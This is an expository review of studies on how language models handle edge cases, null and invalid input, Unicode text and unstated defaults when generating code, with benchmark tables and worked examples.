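A programmer who decides that a function should reject something must still write the exact condition. In *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how well models write these conditions. They collected 304 Java methods from 75 open-source projects. Each method had at least one test that required an exception, an error that interrupts the normal run of a program. They deleted the statements that raised the exceptions and the conditions guarding them, then asked models to restore both.

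The prompt included the stripped method and the tests that required exceptions. It therefore indicated that some inputs had to raise an error, and the model's task was to identify them. A richer prompt, which Zhong and colleagues call ExCoder, added facts from the project, such as the names of available methods and variables, how to construct the right exception, and which lines ran during each test.

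Zhong and colleagues graded the results with the developers' own tests. They then added tests that two programs had generated from the original code, an average of 77 per method. The table gives the percentage of methods that passed on one attempt.

| Model | Developers' tests, basic prompt | Developers' tests, ExCoder | With generated tests, basic prompt | With generated tests, ExCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
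| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.4 | 60.2 | 41.3 | 46.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 61.6 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 61.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 64.5 | 76.3 | 54.1 | 65.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 73.4 | 85.9 | 63.6 | 75.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 82.7 | 95.0 | 65.5 | 77.3 |

Few of GPT-5 Mini's failures with the basic prompt were mistakes about edge cases. Only 85.6% of its attempts compiled, but nearly all of those passed the developers' tests. The model mostly lacked the correct names for things in the project.

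With ExCoder, GPT-5 Mini beat the larger Qwen model by nine percentage points on the developers' tests, but by less than two once the generated tests counted as well. The generated tests require an exception wherever the original code raised one, including in cases where neither the method nor the developers' tests give any reason to expect it. A stronger model has little advantage in guessing such choices. Zhong and colleagues warn that the generated tests do not record what the developers intended.

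They also had two experienced Java programmers and Claude Opus 5 compare the larger Qwen model's passing code with the original. With ExCoder, 263 methods passed the developers' tests, but 65 of them (25%) behaved differently from the original. Of those 65, 41 were too lenient, raising errors on only some of the inputs that the original rejected. Eight were too strict and rejected extra inputs. The other 16 raised errors in the wrong circumstances or damaged the rest of the method. With the basic prompt, 57 of 223 passing methods (26%) differed, so the extra context helped more code pass but did not make the passing code more faithful to the original.

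One of the lenient cases comes from a Java library for the blogging site Tumblr. A video post can contain embed code or a video file, but not both. The original `setData` method, which attaches the file, raises an error whenever the embed code is not null. The only test for this sets the embed code to "something", then attaches a file and expects an error. The model's version passes this test, but it treats an empty string like null and accepts the file.

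Zhong and colleagues point out that programmers commonly check for an unset string in three ways: whether it is null, empty (has no characters) or blank (contains only spaces). The string "Something" is none of these, so a test that uses it is consistent with all three checks.

They count the model's version as wrong because a post could then carry both fields, and the server would receive malformed data. That worry is fair, but an empty embed code contains no video, and a programmer could reasonably treat it as missing. The class's other methods might have shown whether null was its only marker for an unset field, but ExCoder gave the model only their signatures and documentation, not their code. One more test, with the embed code set to an empty string, would have settled how the method should treat that case.

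### How often checks are missing

Several studies sort the bugs in generated code into types, and their figures for missing checks vary widely. In *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024), 15% of the buggy samples handled the main task but omitted a particular case, rising to 24% for Codex, an early OpenAI model. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that problems with null and other data values made up 5–9% of the bugs in Java code from models that included GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B. These percentages are shares of the bugs found, so they don't measure how often generated functions lack a check they need.

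Li and colleagues compared generated code with code that people had written for the same purpose. They used 230 Java tasks from real projects and four small models, DeepSeekCoder 1.3B and 6.7B and Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B and 7B. From each piece of code they extracted the individual conditions in its `if` statements and loops, such as `array == null`. If A is the set of conditions in the generated code and B is the set in the human code, their robustness index is

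RRI = (|A ∩ B| + α|A \ B|) / |B| − 1

The first term counts the conditions that both versions share, and the second counts those that only the generated code has. If the human code checks for null and then loops while `i < array.length`, and the model writes only the loop, the index is 1/2 − 1 = −0.5. On average, 43.1% of the generated code that compiled scored below zero, 42.9% scored zero and 14.1% scored above zero.

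The index is cruder than it looks because it compares only how many conditions each version has, not what they test. Li and colleagues set the weight α to 1, which makes the two terms add up to all the conditions in the generated code and reduces the formula to |A| / |B| − 1. Code that drops a null check and adds a pointless comparison therefore scores zero, the same as a perfect copy.

Their manual inspection of 400 low-scoring snippets is better evidence. About 90% of the problems they found were missing checks for null, a specific value such as a length of zero, a range, or a true-or-false setting. Null checks were the most common omission. But they still used the human code as the standard, so a null check counted as missing even where the description gave no reason to expect null.

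Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, found nearly the opposite about null. They collected C, C++, Java and Rust programs that seven models had written for programming-contest problems. The models included GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, but none of the leading models of 2026. GPT-4.1-mini also classified the errors, and it agreed with human labels on 81–91% of a sample of runtime errors, depending on the language.

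With the plain prompt, 14,322 programs compiled but failed with an error when run. Only 1.7% of these failures came from using a null value. About 41% were out-of-bounds errors, which happen when code accesses a position that a list doesn't have, such as the first item of an empty list. Another 17% came from wrong assumptions about the format of the input.

The two studies measured different things. A contest program reads numbers and text from a file or the keyboard, so its inputs are rarely null, whereas a method in a large project receives objects from other code, which may often be null. Nogueira and colleagues also counted only errors that occurred, while Li and colleagues counted missing conditions whether or not any input would have exposed them.

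The programming language also affects which edge cases cause failures. Null caused 140 of the 4,051 failures in Java but 2 of the 5,700 in Rust, where ordinary references cannot be null. Numeric overflow, which happens when a result is too large for its type, accounted for 44% of the failures in Rust and 5% in Java. Rust stops the program when it detects an overflow in debug mode, while Java silently continues with a wrong number.

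Models recognise missing null checks comparatively well in existing code. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection* (2026), two small models, LLaMA 3.2 and Mistral, detected them with about 60% accuracy, higher than for any other type of Python bug. The study attributes this to the regular form of such bugs.

### Invalid input and input contracts

Some functions' input contracts allow null or empty values. Authors disagree about what a function should do when input breaks its contract. Some say the caller is responsible for obeying the contract, so the function may do anything with invalid input. Others say the function should detect the violation and stop.

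EvalPlus, by Liu and colleagues, discards invalid inputs, so it doesn't test how code handles them. *ContractEval*, by Lim, Hahn and colleagues (2025), includes them and grades models on whether their code rejects them. The benchmark has 364 tasks from the enlarged versions of HumanEval and MBPP. The reference solution for each task includes assertions, which stop the program with an `AssertionError` if a condition is false.

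To create invalid inputs, Lim and colleagues had a language model translate the assertions into logical constraints. A constraint solver then looked for inputs that break a chosen set of assertions and satisfy the rest. A task with n assertions has 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, but no input exists for some of them. HumanEval/113, for example, asserts that the input is a list, that every item is a string, and that every item consists of digits. An item that isn't a string cannot pass the check for digits, so no input breaks only the second assertion.

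Lim and colleagues tested five open models with 12 to 15 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Qwen3, Phi-4-reasoning, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. With the original descriptions, the models solved 75–82% of the tasks on valid input and rejected none of the invalid inputs. When the researchers added the rules to the prompt in words, the models rejected 23–41% of the invalid inputs. When they also added a few examples of invalid input, the models rejected 49–53%.

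The 0% result is weaker evidence against the models than it appears. The benchmark defines rejection as raising an `AssertionError`, which the original descriptions never asked for. Python programmers more often raise a `ValueError` or a `TypeError` for bad input, partly because assertions can be switched off. Lim and colleagues also removed every input that would crash the reference solution without its assertions. This is reasonable for testing deliberate checks, but it leaves only inputs that ordinary code can process without crashing.

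An input can violate a task's contract and still be harmless. The function in HumanEval/113 counts the odd digits in each string of a list, and each string is supposed to consist only of digits. An empty string fails the assertion that checks this, because `"".isdigit()` is false in Python. Without the assertion, the function correctly finds no odd digits in it. It is debatable whether an empty string "consists only of digits", and the task's author may never have meant to exclude it. Lim and colleagues tried to filter out contracts that didn't match the task, but they relied on OpenAI's o4-mini to judge this, and it approved 88% of them.

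The results with stated rules are more informative because the model doesn't have to infer the rules. In one task, the prompt said that the first input must be a non-empty string and the second a string of length one. The DeepSeek model wrote assertions for both lengths but didn't check that the inputs were strings. After seeing examples in which numbers caused an `AssertionError`, it checked the types as well. The examples also showed which error the benchmark required, which may explain part of the improvement. However, examples without the written rules didn't help in an earlier comparison.

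*Beyond Postconditions* found that models do better when they only have to write the contract down. A model that can describe valid input when asked may therefore still write a function that never checks for it. Model-written contracts can also be incomplete, and *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark in which models write formal specifications as well as code, gives examples that accept input the problem rules out.

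Some invalid inputs call for an error much more clearly than the empty string in HumanEval/113 does. One draft that Haeri and Ghelichi print divides a sum of money in cents into n shares and returns an empty list if n is zero, so an input of ten cents goes unallocated. Few people writing such a description would want that result, even if they didn't mention the case.

### Checks that hide errors

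Too much checking can do as much harm as too little. This short Python function adds up the prices of some orders:

```python
def total_price(orders):
    try:
        return sum(order.price for order in orders)
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

The last two lines are a broad exception handler that catches almost any error and returns 0 instead. The function correctly returns 0 if there are no orders, but it also returns 0 if `orders` is null, if any order lacks a price, or if a colleague renames `price` elsewhere in the program. A shop could report no sales for a week before anyone noticed. Without the handler, the function would still return 0 for an empty list but would stop with an error in the other three cases.

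*AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-written code, describes a consistent tendency of code-generating models to hide errors, through patterns such as silently caught exceptions, broad handlers, and return values that look like success. According to the paper, reviewers miss such code because human programmers make this kind of mistake less often and in different forms.

A raw count of handlers wouldn't prove the point, since customs differ. *Exceptional Behaviors* (2026) explains that Python has a recognised style that uses many `try` and `except` blocks. For example, a programmer looks up a key in a dictionary and catches the `KeyError` if it isn't there. This narrow handler catches only the error it names, so a misspelt variable would still stop the program. The style can be wasteful (one method in the study raised a `KeyError` on 2,729 of 2,731 calls), but it doesn't hide unrelated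 faults.

Li and colleagues found that models used exception handlers no more often than humans did in Java tasks. About 3% of the human code contained one, compared with 1–3% of the models' code. The models they tested were small and dated from 2024, and Java programmers tend to prevent foreseeable errors with an `if` statement, so this result is weak evidence of how newer models write Python.

They also forced models to write more checks, which did not consistently improve correctness. Wherever `if` was already among a model's three most likely next words, they raised its probability until the model usually produced it. The smaller Qwen model went from 1.97 conditions per method to 5.40, compared with 2.03 in the human code, and solved five fewer of the 230 tasks. DeepSeekCoder 6.7B went from 1.45 to 2.99 and solved five more.

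*ContractEval* reports a similar trade-off. The prompts that got models to reject about half of the invalid inputs also lowered the models' success on valid inputs, by 2 points for Phi-4-reasoning and up to 12 points for Gemma 3. Lim and colleagues don't break down the reasons. The drop could come from checks that reject valid inputs, or from a longer prompt that distracts the model from the main task. When Zhong and colleagues supplied tests, only 8 of the 263 methods that passed with ExCoder were too strict.

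Tests often don't show what error-handling code does. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) checked which lines added by coding agents to Python and Java projects were run by any test.

| Kind of line added | Not run by any test, Java | Not run by any test, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a `try`/`catch` block | 86.0% | 81.0% |
| Raising an exception | 67.5% | 82.3% |
| `if` statement | 13.3% | 62.5% |
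| Assignment | 16.1% | 63.1% |

The contrast is sharper in Java, although the sample is small, with 43 lines in `try`/`catch` blocks and 80 that raise exceptions. In Python, tests missed most lines of every kind. Given these figures, the tests would probably have missed a handler that returned 0 instead of an error, although the handlers may have been correct.

### How Unicode text breaks simple code

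Unicode, the standard computers use to represent text, assigns a number called a code point to each letter, digit, accent or symbol. One visible character may consist of several code points. For example, é can be a single code point or a plain e followed by a combining accent, which attaches to the character before it. The two versions look the same on screen, but Python's `len()` counts code points, so it returns 1 for the first and 2 for the second.

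```python
"\u00e9" == "e\u0301"    # False: é as one code point, then as two
"Noe\u0308l"[::-1]       # the two dots move from the e to the l
"²".isdigit()            # True
int("²")                 # ValueError
"ß".upper()              # "SS"
```

The first line shows why a customer called René might not find his account if he registered on one device and logged in on another that encoded the é differently. Normalisation fixes this by converting equivalent sequences to one standard form. NFC combines a letter and its accent into one code point where possible, and NFD separates them. Converting both versions of é to either form makes them equal.

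In the second line, `[::-1]` reverses the order of the code points. "Noël" here contains an e followed by a combining diaeresis, so in the reversed string the diaeresis follows the l and attaches to that instead. If the word ended in an accented letter written this way, the accent would come first in the reversed string, with no letter before it. The Spanish flag consists of two code points that stand for the letters E and S, so reversing it produces S and E, the flag of Sweden.

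NFC would fix "Noël" because Unicode has a single code point for ë. It wouldn't fix the flag, or a letter and accent that have no combined form. To reverse text safely, code has to split it into visible characters first.

The reference solution for HumanEval/113, as *ContractEval* prints it, asserts that every string in the input passes Python's `isdigit()` and then calls `int()` on each character. These two functions accept different characters. `isdigit()` accepts the superscript ² because Unicode classes it as a digit, but `int()` accepts only decimal digits, the kind that can form ordinary numbers. The list ["²"] therefore satisfies the contract but crashes the function. Checking with `isdecimal()` would prevent this, since it matches what `int()` accepts. The contract also rejects the empty string, which the rest of the function would handle without error.

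A stronger form of normalisation, NFKC, also replaces characters that Unicode regards as variants of others, including ², which becomes an ordinary 2. But this turns "10²" into "102", so a program that was supposed to reject the text would read it as the number 102.

The German ß traditionally has no capital, so `upper()` turns it into SS. The longer result can overflow a fixed-width field or shift the positions of later letters. `lower()` leaves ß unchanged, so "straße" and "STRASSE" still differ after both are in lower case. Case folding (`casefold()` in Python), which exists for comparing text, turns ß into ss and makes the two strings equal.

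A few words in a docstring can settle most of these cases.

| Case | Wording that leaves it open | Wording that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| "²" as input | "Convert a string of digits to an integer" | "Accept only the digits 0 to 9", so the function rejects it |
| Two spellings of é | "Return whether two names match" | "Compare the names after NFC normalisation", so they match |
| "straße" and "STRASSE" | "Compare two words, ignoring case" | "Compare the words after Unicode case folding", so they match |
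| Reversing "Noël" | "Reverse the string" | "Reverse the order of the visible characters", so the dots stay on the e |

Some wordings that leave Unicode handling open still imply an answer. Someone who asks whether two names match does not want the result to depend on an invisible difference in encoding, so a competent reader who knows about combining accents should normalise the names before comparing them, but should not normalise in a function that checks whether two files are identical. "Reverse the string" implies less. If the result is for people to read, the accent should stay with its letter, but the author of a programming exercise probably had only unaccented English in mind.

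The seemingly precise phrase "regardless of case" in HumanEval/16, the task of counting distinct characters, leaves the correct answer unclear for some Unicode strings. For "ßSS", converting to lower case gives two distinct characters and case folding gives one. A German reader might well say two, since ß is a separate letter. In Turkish, the capital of i is İ and the lower-case form of I is ı, so a docstring about ignoring case also has to specify the language. Neither `lower()` nor `casefold()` follows the Turkish rule.

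### Unicode in generated code

No published study appears to isolate Unicode mistakes in generated code, so there is no reliable estimate of how often they occur. *RepoTransBench* (2024), a benchmark in which models translate whole projects between programming languages, lists encoding problems as a type of failure. In one example, the translated project contained an emoji, but its settings allowed only US-ASCII, a character set limited to unaccented English letters, digits and common symbols.

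The closest measurement is *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and colleagues, 2026), for which programmers wrote 300 tasks in ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Turkish. Most of the tasks are based on problems the programmers had met in their own work. The tasks deliberately leave the local difficulty unstated, but every tested behaviour had to be inferable from the instruction, the data, or knowledge common among adults or programmers in the country concerned. A language model and two rounds of human reviewers checked this, and the team rejected about a quarter of the tasks that reached review. The benchmark tries to test only what Yao and colleagues call implied behaviour.

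One Japanese task is to make log messages fit a terminal 40 columns wide. A Japanese character normally takes up two columns, an English letter takes one, and some code points are invisible and take none, so `len()` gives the wrong width. The text also contains rare variants of common characters, such as a second code point for 神 ("god"). Normalising the text would replace these with the common forms. The instruction is only to change the layout, so a careful reader would infer that the characters must stay the same, and the tests check that they do.

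GPT-5.5 did best of the six models that Kim and colleagues tested, passing 63.1% of its attempts. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 followed closely. GPT-5.4 passed about 31%, which suggests that such figures go out of date quickly. Translating the instructions into English changed the results by no more than seven points in the three languages tested, so trouble reading the instructions doesn't explain most failures.

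These scores cover much more than Unicode handling. The largest category, with 129 of the 300 tasks, covers cultural and other matters such as calendars, German sales tax and Czech heating bills. The three leading models had pass rates of 65–71% on text conversion, which includes normalisation but also German spelling reform and converting between scripts. Their pass rates were only 53–56% on text handling, which includes comparing user names and searching documents, but that category has just 18 tasks. Kim and colleagues suggest that text conversion is easier because standard libraries already provide much of what is needed, whereas the default tools for text handling often give wrong results.

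The Turkish case rule appears in one of the text-handling tasks, which is to find duplicate user names in a customer database. A correct solution has to normalise the names and convert the two Turkish pairs of i before it applies case folding. Across all six models, fewer than a third of attempts succeeded. Most Turkish programmers would know the rule, but Kim and colleagues report no scores for human programmers, so it is unclear how many would have remembered to apply it.

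## How a model decides when the specification is silent

A model usually fills a given gap in a specification the same way on each attempt. In DevIntent, for instance, a model's five solutions to a problem nearly always treated the deleted rule in the same way. This consistency could come from patterns that are common in training code, examples in the prompt, training that rewards code for passing tests, or cues such as names, types and neighbouring functions.

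Experiments have shown that neighbouring code and examples can change a model's default. Misleading names also change how models interpret code, but experiments haven't shown that names determine what a new function does with an empty list. The roles of common patterns, type declarations and test-based rewards are still largely conjecture.

### Defaults with nothing to copy

*Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured defaults by having coding agents extend a small Python web application. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. Each had to add an endpoint (an address where the application returns data) for a single task on a to-do list. The researchers first removed all existing endpoints so that the agents had nothing similar to imitate. They then recorded how the agents made six choices that the hidden tests left open.

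| Choice | The agents' default | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Format of an identifier | A number, 1 | Text, "1" |
| Field names | `project_id` | `projectId` |
| Shape of the response | The data alone | The data inside a wrapper named `data` |
| Name of a true-or-false field | `completed` | `is_completed` |
| Reporting an error | Return the error directly | Raise an error for a central handler |
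| Turning a priority into a label | Look it up in a dictionary | A chain of `if` statements |

The agents chose the default in 359 of 360 runs. Zhu and colleagues describe these defaults as the most direct way to write the required behaviour, since each alternative adds something the task gives no reason to include. The result fits the popular explanation that models reproduce whatever is most common in their training code. It also fits a preference for the simplest code, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations because the simplest code is often also the most common.

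Frequency alone doesn't explain every default. In *Solution or Skeleton?*, Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2026) studied why small open models sometimes complete a function by writing a comment such as `# Your code here`. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B began 34.8% of its HumanEval solutions with such a comment, but none of the 23,617 documented functions in a sample of public Python files began that way.

The models did learn that unfinished stubs tend to occur together. In the same files, a documented function was a stub 12.6% of the time if the file contained another stub, and 0.4% of the time otherwise. Zhang and colleagues gave models the real text of such files up to where a function's code should begin. The median model left the function unfinished 34.5% of the time when that text contained a stub, almost exactly the true rate of 34.3%, and 1.1% of the time when it did not. Some of this match may come from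 memorization, because about 41% of the models' first lines were identical to the originals.

A model's defaults seem less likely to match what the author wants when a requirement applies only under some condition, as edge-case rules do. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), a study of prompts in general, found that models reliably met 41.1% of the requirements that a prompt left out, but only 22.9% of the conditional ones. Unstated requirements were also almost twice as likely as stated ones to be met less reliably after a model update, so an author who relies on a default may lose it in the next version.

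Rewards could shape defaults too. Developers often train code models by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and a reward for passing tests is easy to compute. If the tests require a function to return 0 for an empty list, training should favour returning 0. If no test includes an empty list, the reward is the same whatever the code does with one, and the model's earlier default may survive. This is plausible but still a conjecture. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, with tests that require different results for empty lists, and compare their defaults on new tasks.

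### Cues from nearby code, names and types

Zhu and colleagues next restored the endpoints and rewrote all of them to use the opposite of each default. The agents now followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs. Their instructions were to follow its conventions, so the result doesn't show a spontaneous preference, but they still had to work out those conventions themselves.

The agents were much more likely to adopt the alternative when the examples of it were closely related to the new endpoint, which retrieves a task. They adopted it in 347 of 360 runs when only the three existing endpoints for tasks used it, but in 13 of 360 when only the three endpoints for projects did. Which of the task files contained the examples could also matter. GPT-6 Sol never copied text identifiers from the endpoints that create and update tasks, but always copied them from the endpoints that update and list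 tasks. This may be because listing tasks is more similar to retrieving one than creating or updating them is.

The pattern also held in four open-source projects in Python, Go and TypeScript. Agents copied the error handling of the nearest code in all 945 test-passing runs that the researchers could classify. None of these experiments varied the treatment of null or empty input. But if the result carries over to such input, a model adding a method to a class whose other methods return null when given null will probably make the new method do the same, even if code elsewhere in the project follows a different convention.

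In Zhang and colleagues' study, a single unfinished function above the task raised the rate of unfinished answers by at least 50 percentage points in each of 21 comparable models. The rate was also about 17 points higher when an opening comment gave the file's path as `hw3/utils.py`, which suggests homework, than when it gave `project/utils.py`. These results apply to models that continue a file, as autocompletion in an editor does. The pattern disappeared when models answered freely in a chat.

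Names inside the code also influence models. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, replaced the names in working functions with names from unrelated code, without changing the functions' behaviour. Models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini often described what the new names suggested rather than what the code did. It's a reasonable guess that a function called `unique` would likewise push a model towards the sorted output of NumPy's function of that name. But the study used old models and mostly measured how they read existing code.

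The evidence on types is weaker. A model has probably seen many functions that check a nullable parameter, such as Kotlin's `String?`, for null. In Zhu and colleagues' application, the database stored identifiers as integers and the agents returned integers, as they would if they were following the type. But returning the stored value unchanged also takes the least code. To isolate the effect of the type, an experiment would have to change only the declaration.

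### Inferring a rule from examples

Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, tested whether examples can override a default. They wrote 20 task descriptions, each compatible with two rules, A and B. One description doesn't say whether to keep entries that are empty after trimming (rule A) or drop them (rule B). Splitting "a,,b" at the commas, for example, gives ["a", "", "b"] under rule A and ["a", "b"] under rule B. Other descriptions leave open how to handle ties, values exactly on a boundary, or a final chunk that is shorter than the rest.

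The experiment is easiest to follow with the task of removing duplicates from a list. Rule A keeps the remaining numbers in order of first appearance, and rule B sorts them. The model wrote a separate program in each of these conditions:

- It saw only the description.
- It also saw three inputs, such as [3, 1, 3, 2], without the expected outputs.
- It saw the same inputs with outputs that follow rule A, here [3, 1, 2].
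- It saw the same inputs with outputs that follow rule B, here [1, 2, 3].
- It saw the description with rule A or rule B added in words.

Liang and colleagues ran each program on 30 new inputs for which the two rules give different answers and, where possible, on up to ten more for which the rules agree. A program counted as following a rule only if its output matched that rule on every input. Six sets of inputs per description gave 120 instances, and the researchers ran the whole experiment three times on five open models. They switched off the reasoning mode of the newer Qwen models.

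The table gives the percentage of programs that followed each rule. The last column is the share of instances in which the model followed A when the tests showed A and also followed B when they showed B.

| Model | Followed A: description only | Followed A: tests for A | Followed A: rule in words | Followed B: description only | Followed B: tests for B | Followed B: rule in words | Followed both sets of tests |
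|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.8 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 10.0 | 21.1 | 65.0 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 70.0 | 65.3 | 68.9 | 5.8 | 31.7 | 43.3 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.2 | 88.1 | 100.0 | 5.8 | 32.5 | 88.6 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0 | 92.5 | 100.0 | 25.0 | 66.9 | 100.0 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 81.4 | 95.6 | 100.0 | 14.7 | 70.3 | 100.0 | 65.8 |

Rule A was usually the default, so tests for A mostly matched what the model would have done anyway. The tests for B are more informative. They raised the share of Qwen3.8-27B's programs that followed B from 14.7% to 70.3%. Test inputs without expected outputs raised it only to 21.1%, so most of the change came from the outputs. The model followed B every time when the prompt stated the rule in words, so lack of programming skill can't explain why almost 30% of its programs didn't follow B despite the tests. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B,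 which often failed even with the rule in words, lack of skill is a large part of the explanation.

Some defaults were much harder to shift than others. Qwen3.8-27B followed both sets of tests on every input set in every run for nine of the 20 descriptions, but never did so for three others. The small difference between the two 27B models could easily be due to chance.

When asked to remove duplicates, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote `list(set(data))` whether the tests showed rule A or rule B. As in ChatGPT's answer to HumanEval/58, converting the data to a set lost its order, so the program followed neither rule on the new inputs. When the tests showed rule A, Qwen3.6-27B wrote a loop that tracked the values already seen, and when they showed rule B, it wrote `sorted(set(data))`.

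Liang and colleagues also measured how much examples help on ordinary benchmarks. On MBPP+, an enlarged version of MBPP, giving the expected outputs as well as the inputs raised accuracy by 3.5 to 7.5 points, depending on the model. On HumanEval+ the gain was clear only for Qwen3.8-27B, and on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, no model showed a clear gain. On both HumanEval+ and MBPP+, every model was less accurate with incorrect outputs than with correct ones, by about 30 points on each benchmark for Qwen3.8-27B.

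A test that exposes bugs well may not be especially good at conveying a rule. In a third experiment, the researchers compared sets of three tests that caught 92.3% of a collection of faulty programs with sets that caught 62.0%. Used as examples in the prompt, both kinds of set led to almost the same accuracy, with differences between −0.6 and +1.1 points. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the sets that caught more bugs.

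Newer models did better in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026), which gave Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 small tasks with one open question each, such as whether a function for the volume of a sphere should reject a negative radius. The key tests used only tasks where the model's default was the opposite of the behaviour Mitsui wanted. The prompt named the open question and gave one input with its required result. Both models' code produced that result every time. It also applied the same decision to inputs not in the prompt, in nine of nine tasks for Sonnet 5 and ten of ten for GPT-5.5.

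This success doesn't show that newer models can infer a rule from tests alone, because Mitsui's prompts told the model which question the example settled. Zhu and colleagues gave some agents an unexplained code example that conflicted with all the existing endpoints. GPT-6 Sol produced working code in the example's style in all 30 runs, but Sonnet 4.6 did so in only eight of 30. When a written rule specified that style and gave it priority over the existing code, the two agents together succeeded in 59 of 60 runs.

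A written rule can itself leave cases undefined. One of Mitsui's rules required invalid input to raise an error, and another required a function to preserve the type of the number it received. When the prompt contained only the second rule, both models' code returned 29.75 for `octagonal_number(3.5)`. When it contained all twelve rules, both models treated a decimal number as invalid and raised a `TypeError`. Removing the rule about invalid input restored 29.75, while removing any one of the ten unrelated rules did not. The rule never defined "invalid", so which inputs it covered depended on the models' defaults.

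### When all the samples agree

Some methods try to detect unclear prompts by sampling several programs from the same model and running them on the same inputs. If the programs behave differently, the method treats the prompt as ambiguous and may ask the user a question. If they all behave the same way, it returns one of them.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, show how this can fail. They treat two programs P and P′ as equivalent on a set of test inputs T if

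P(x) = P′(x) for every x in T

Semantic collapse occurs when all the programs that a model produces for an underspecified prompt are equivalent. It is benign if their shared behaviour is what the prompt's author intended and detrimental if it isn't, so the programs alone are not enough to tell which kind has occurred.

Richter and Papadakis tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on MBPP+, HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench, using both the original prompts and versions rewritten to be unclear. They normally sampled up to ten programs per task and stopped as soon as one behaved differently from the first. In the main experiments, they took the inputs from each benchmark's own tests and used those tests to judge which behaviour was correct.

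Even if ten sampled programs agree, the model may behave differently on other attempts. If it would do so on a fraction ε of its attempts, the chance that none of k samples shows this is (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ten samples and ε = 0.26, that chance is about 5%. Detecting an ε of 0.01 with the same confidence takes about 300 samples. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this many samples would cost more than $391 for one pass through MBPP+ with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

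Even with the original prompts, detrimental collapse affected over 3% of HumanEval tasks, 10–16% of MBPP tasks and 18–32% of LiveCodeBench tasks. Rewriting the prompts raised the MBPP figure to 23–55% but made almost no difference on LiveCodeBench, which suggests that many of the LiveCodeBench failures came from hard problems rather than unclear descriptions.

"Detrimental" here means wrong according to the benchmark, which may itself be unreasonable. In MBPP/294, the task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, but the tests require the largest integer and ignore decimals, which few human readers would guess. Still, someone who did want the largest integer would get the wrong program every time, and couldn't detect the error by comparing samples, because they all agree.

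Agreement also depends on the inputs, because two programs that differ only on null count as equivalent if T doesn't contain null. MBPP+ and HumanEval+ come from EvalPlus, which excludes invalid inputs, so some of the models that appeared to collapse may have produced programs that behave differently on such inputs. When Richter and Papadakis replaced the benchmark's inputs with 1,000 generated ones, detrimental collapse became slightly more common in most of the rewritten benchmarks.

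A question may therefore still be needed when these methods find no disagreement. Disagreement can justify a question, but it doesn't prove that the task is ambiguous, since a model may make different mistakes on a clear one.

Richter and Papadakis simulated a method that asks questions when the generated programs disagree. They used GPT-4.1-mini on the ambiguous MBPP prompts, with another language model answering the questions. Accuracy rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with 75.8% for the original prompts. On 23% of the tasks, the first ten programs all agreed on a wrong answer (a "detrimental collapse"), so the method asked no questions. The rate of detrimental collapse had risen to 48.7% by the end, but this does not show that the questions did harm. A conversation ended only when all the programs agreed, so every task that still had a wrong answer counted as a detrimental collapse.

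### Edge cases in reasoning traces

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. They could use these steps to identify cases that the specification omits. *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (Halim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,150 traces from five open models (DeepSeek-R1-7B, QwQ-32B and three sizes of Qwen3) on 230 Python tasks. One trace, from Qwen3-1.7B, discusses what would happen if a field was empty or a dictionary key was missing.

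The Qwen3 models and QwQ-32B considered edge cases in more than 80% of their traces. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, Halim and colleagues give a range of 15% to 46% that covers four kinds of step, including this one. They class considering edge cases as reflection, the phase in which a model reviews code it has already drafted. But these figures don't establish how often models thought of edge cases before writing code, because some traces contained no draft and the researchers may have labelled an edge case that came up earlier as a constraint or an ambiguity.

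Considering edge cases was at most weakly associated with correct code. Writing unit tests within the trace had the strongest association of any step, but it was also weak. Noting ambiguity was associated with slightly less correct code, perhaps because unclear tasks are harder. Turning reasoning off made little difference to the Qwen3 models overall. The 14B model solved 30.9% of tasks with reasoning and 30.0% without, while the 1.7B model solved 21.3% with reasoning and 24.8% without. A model can also identify a problem without fixing it, as when Qwen3-1.7B wrote in one trace that its code might not handle every case and submitted it anyway.

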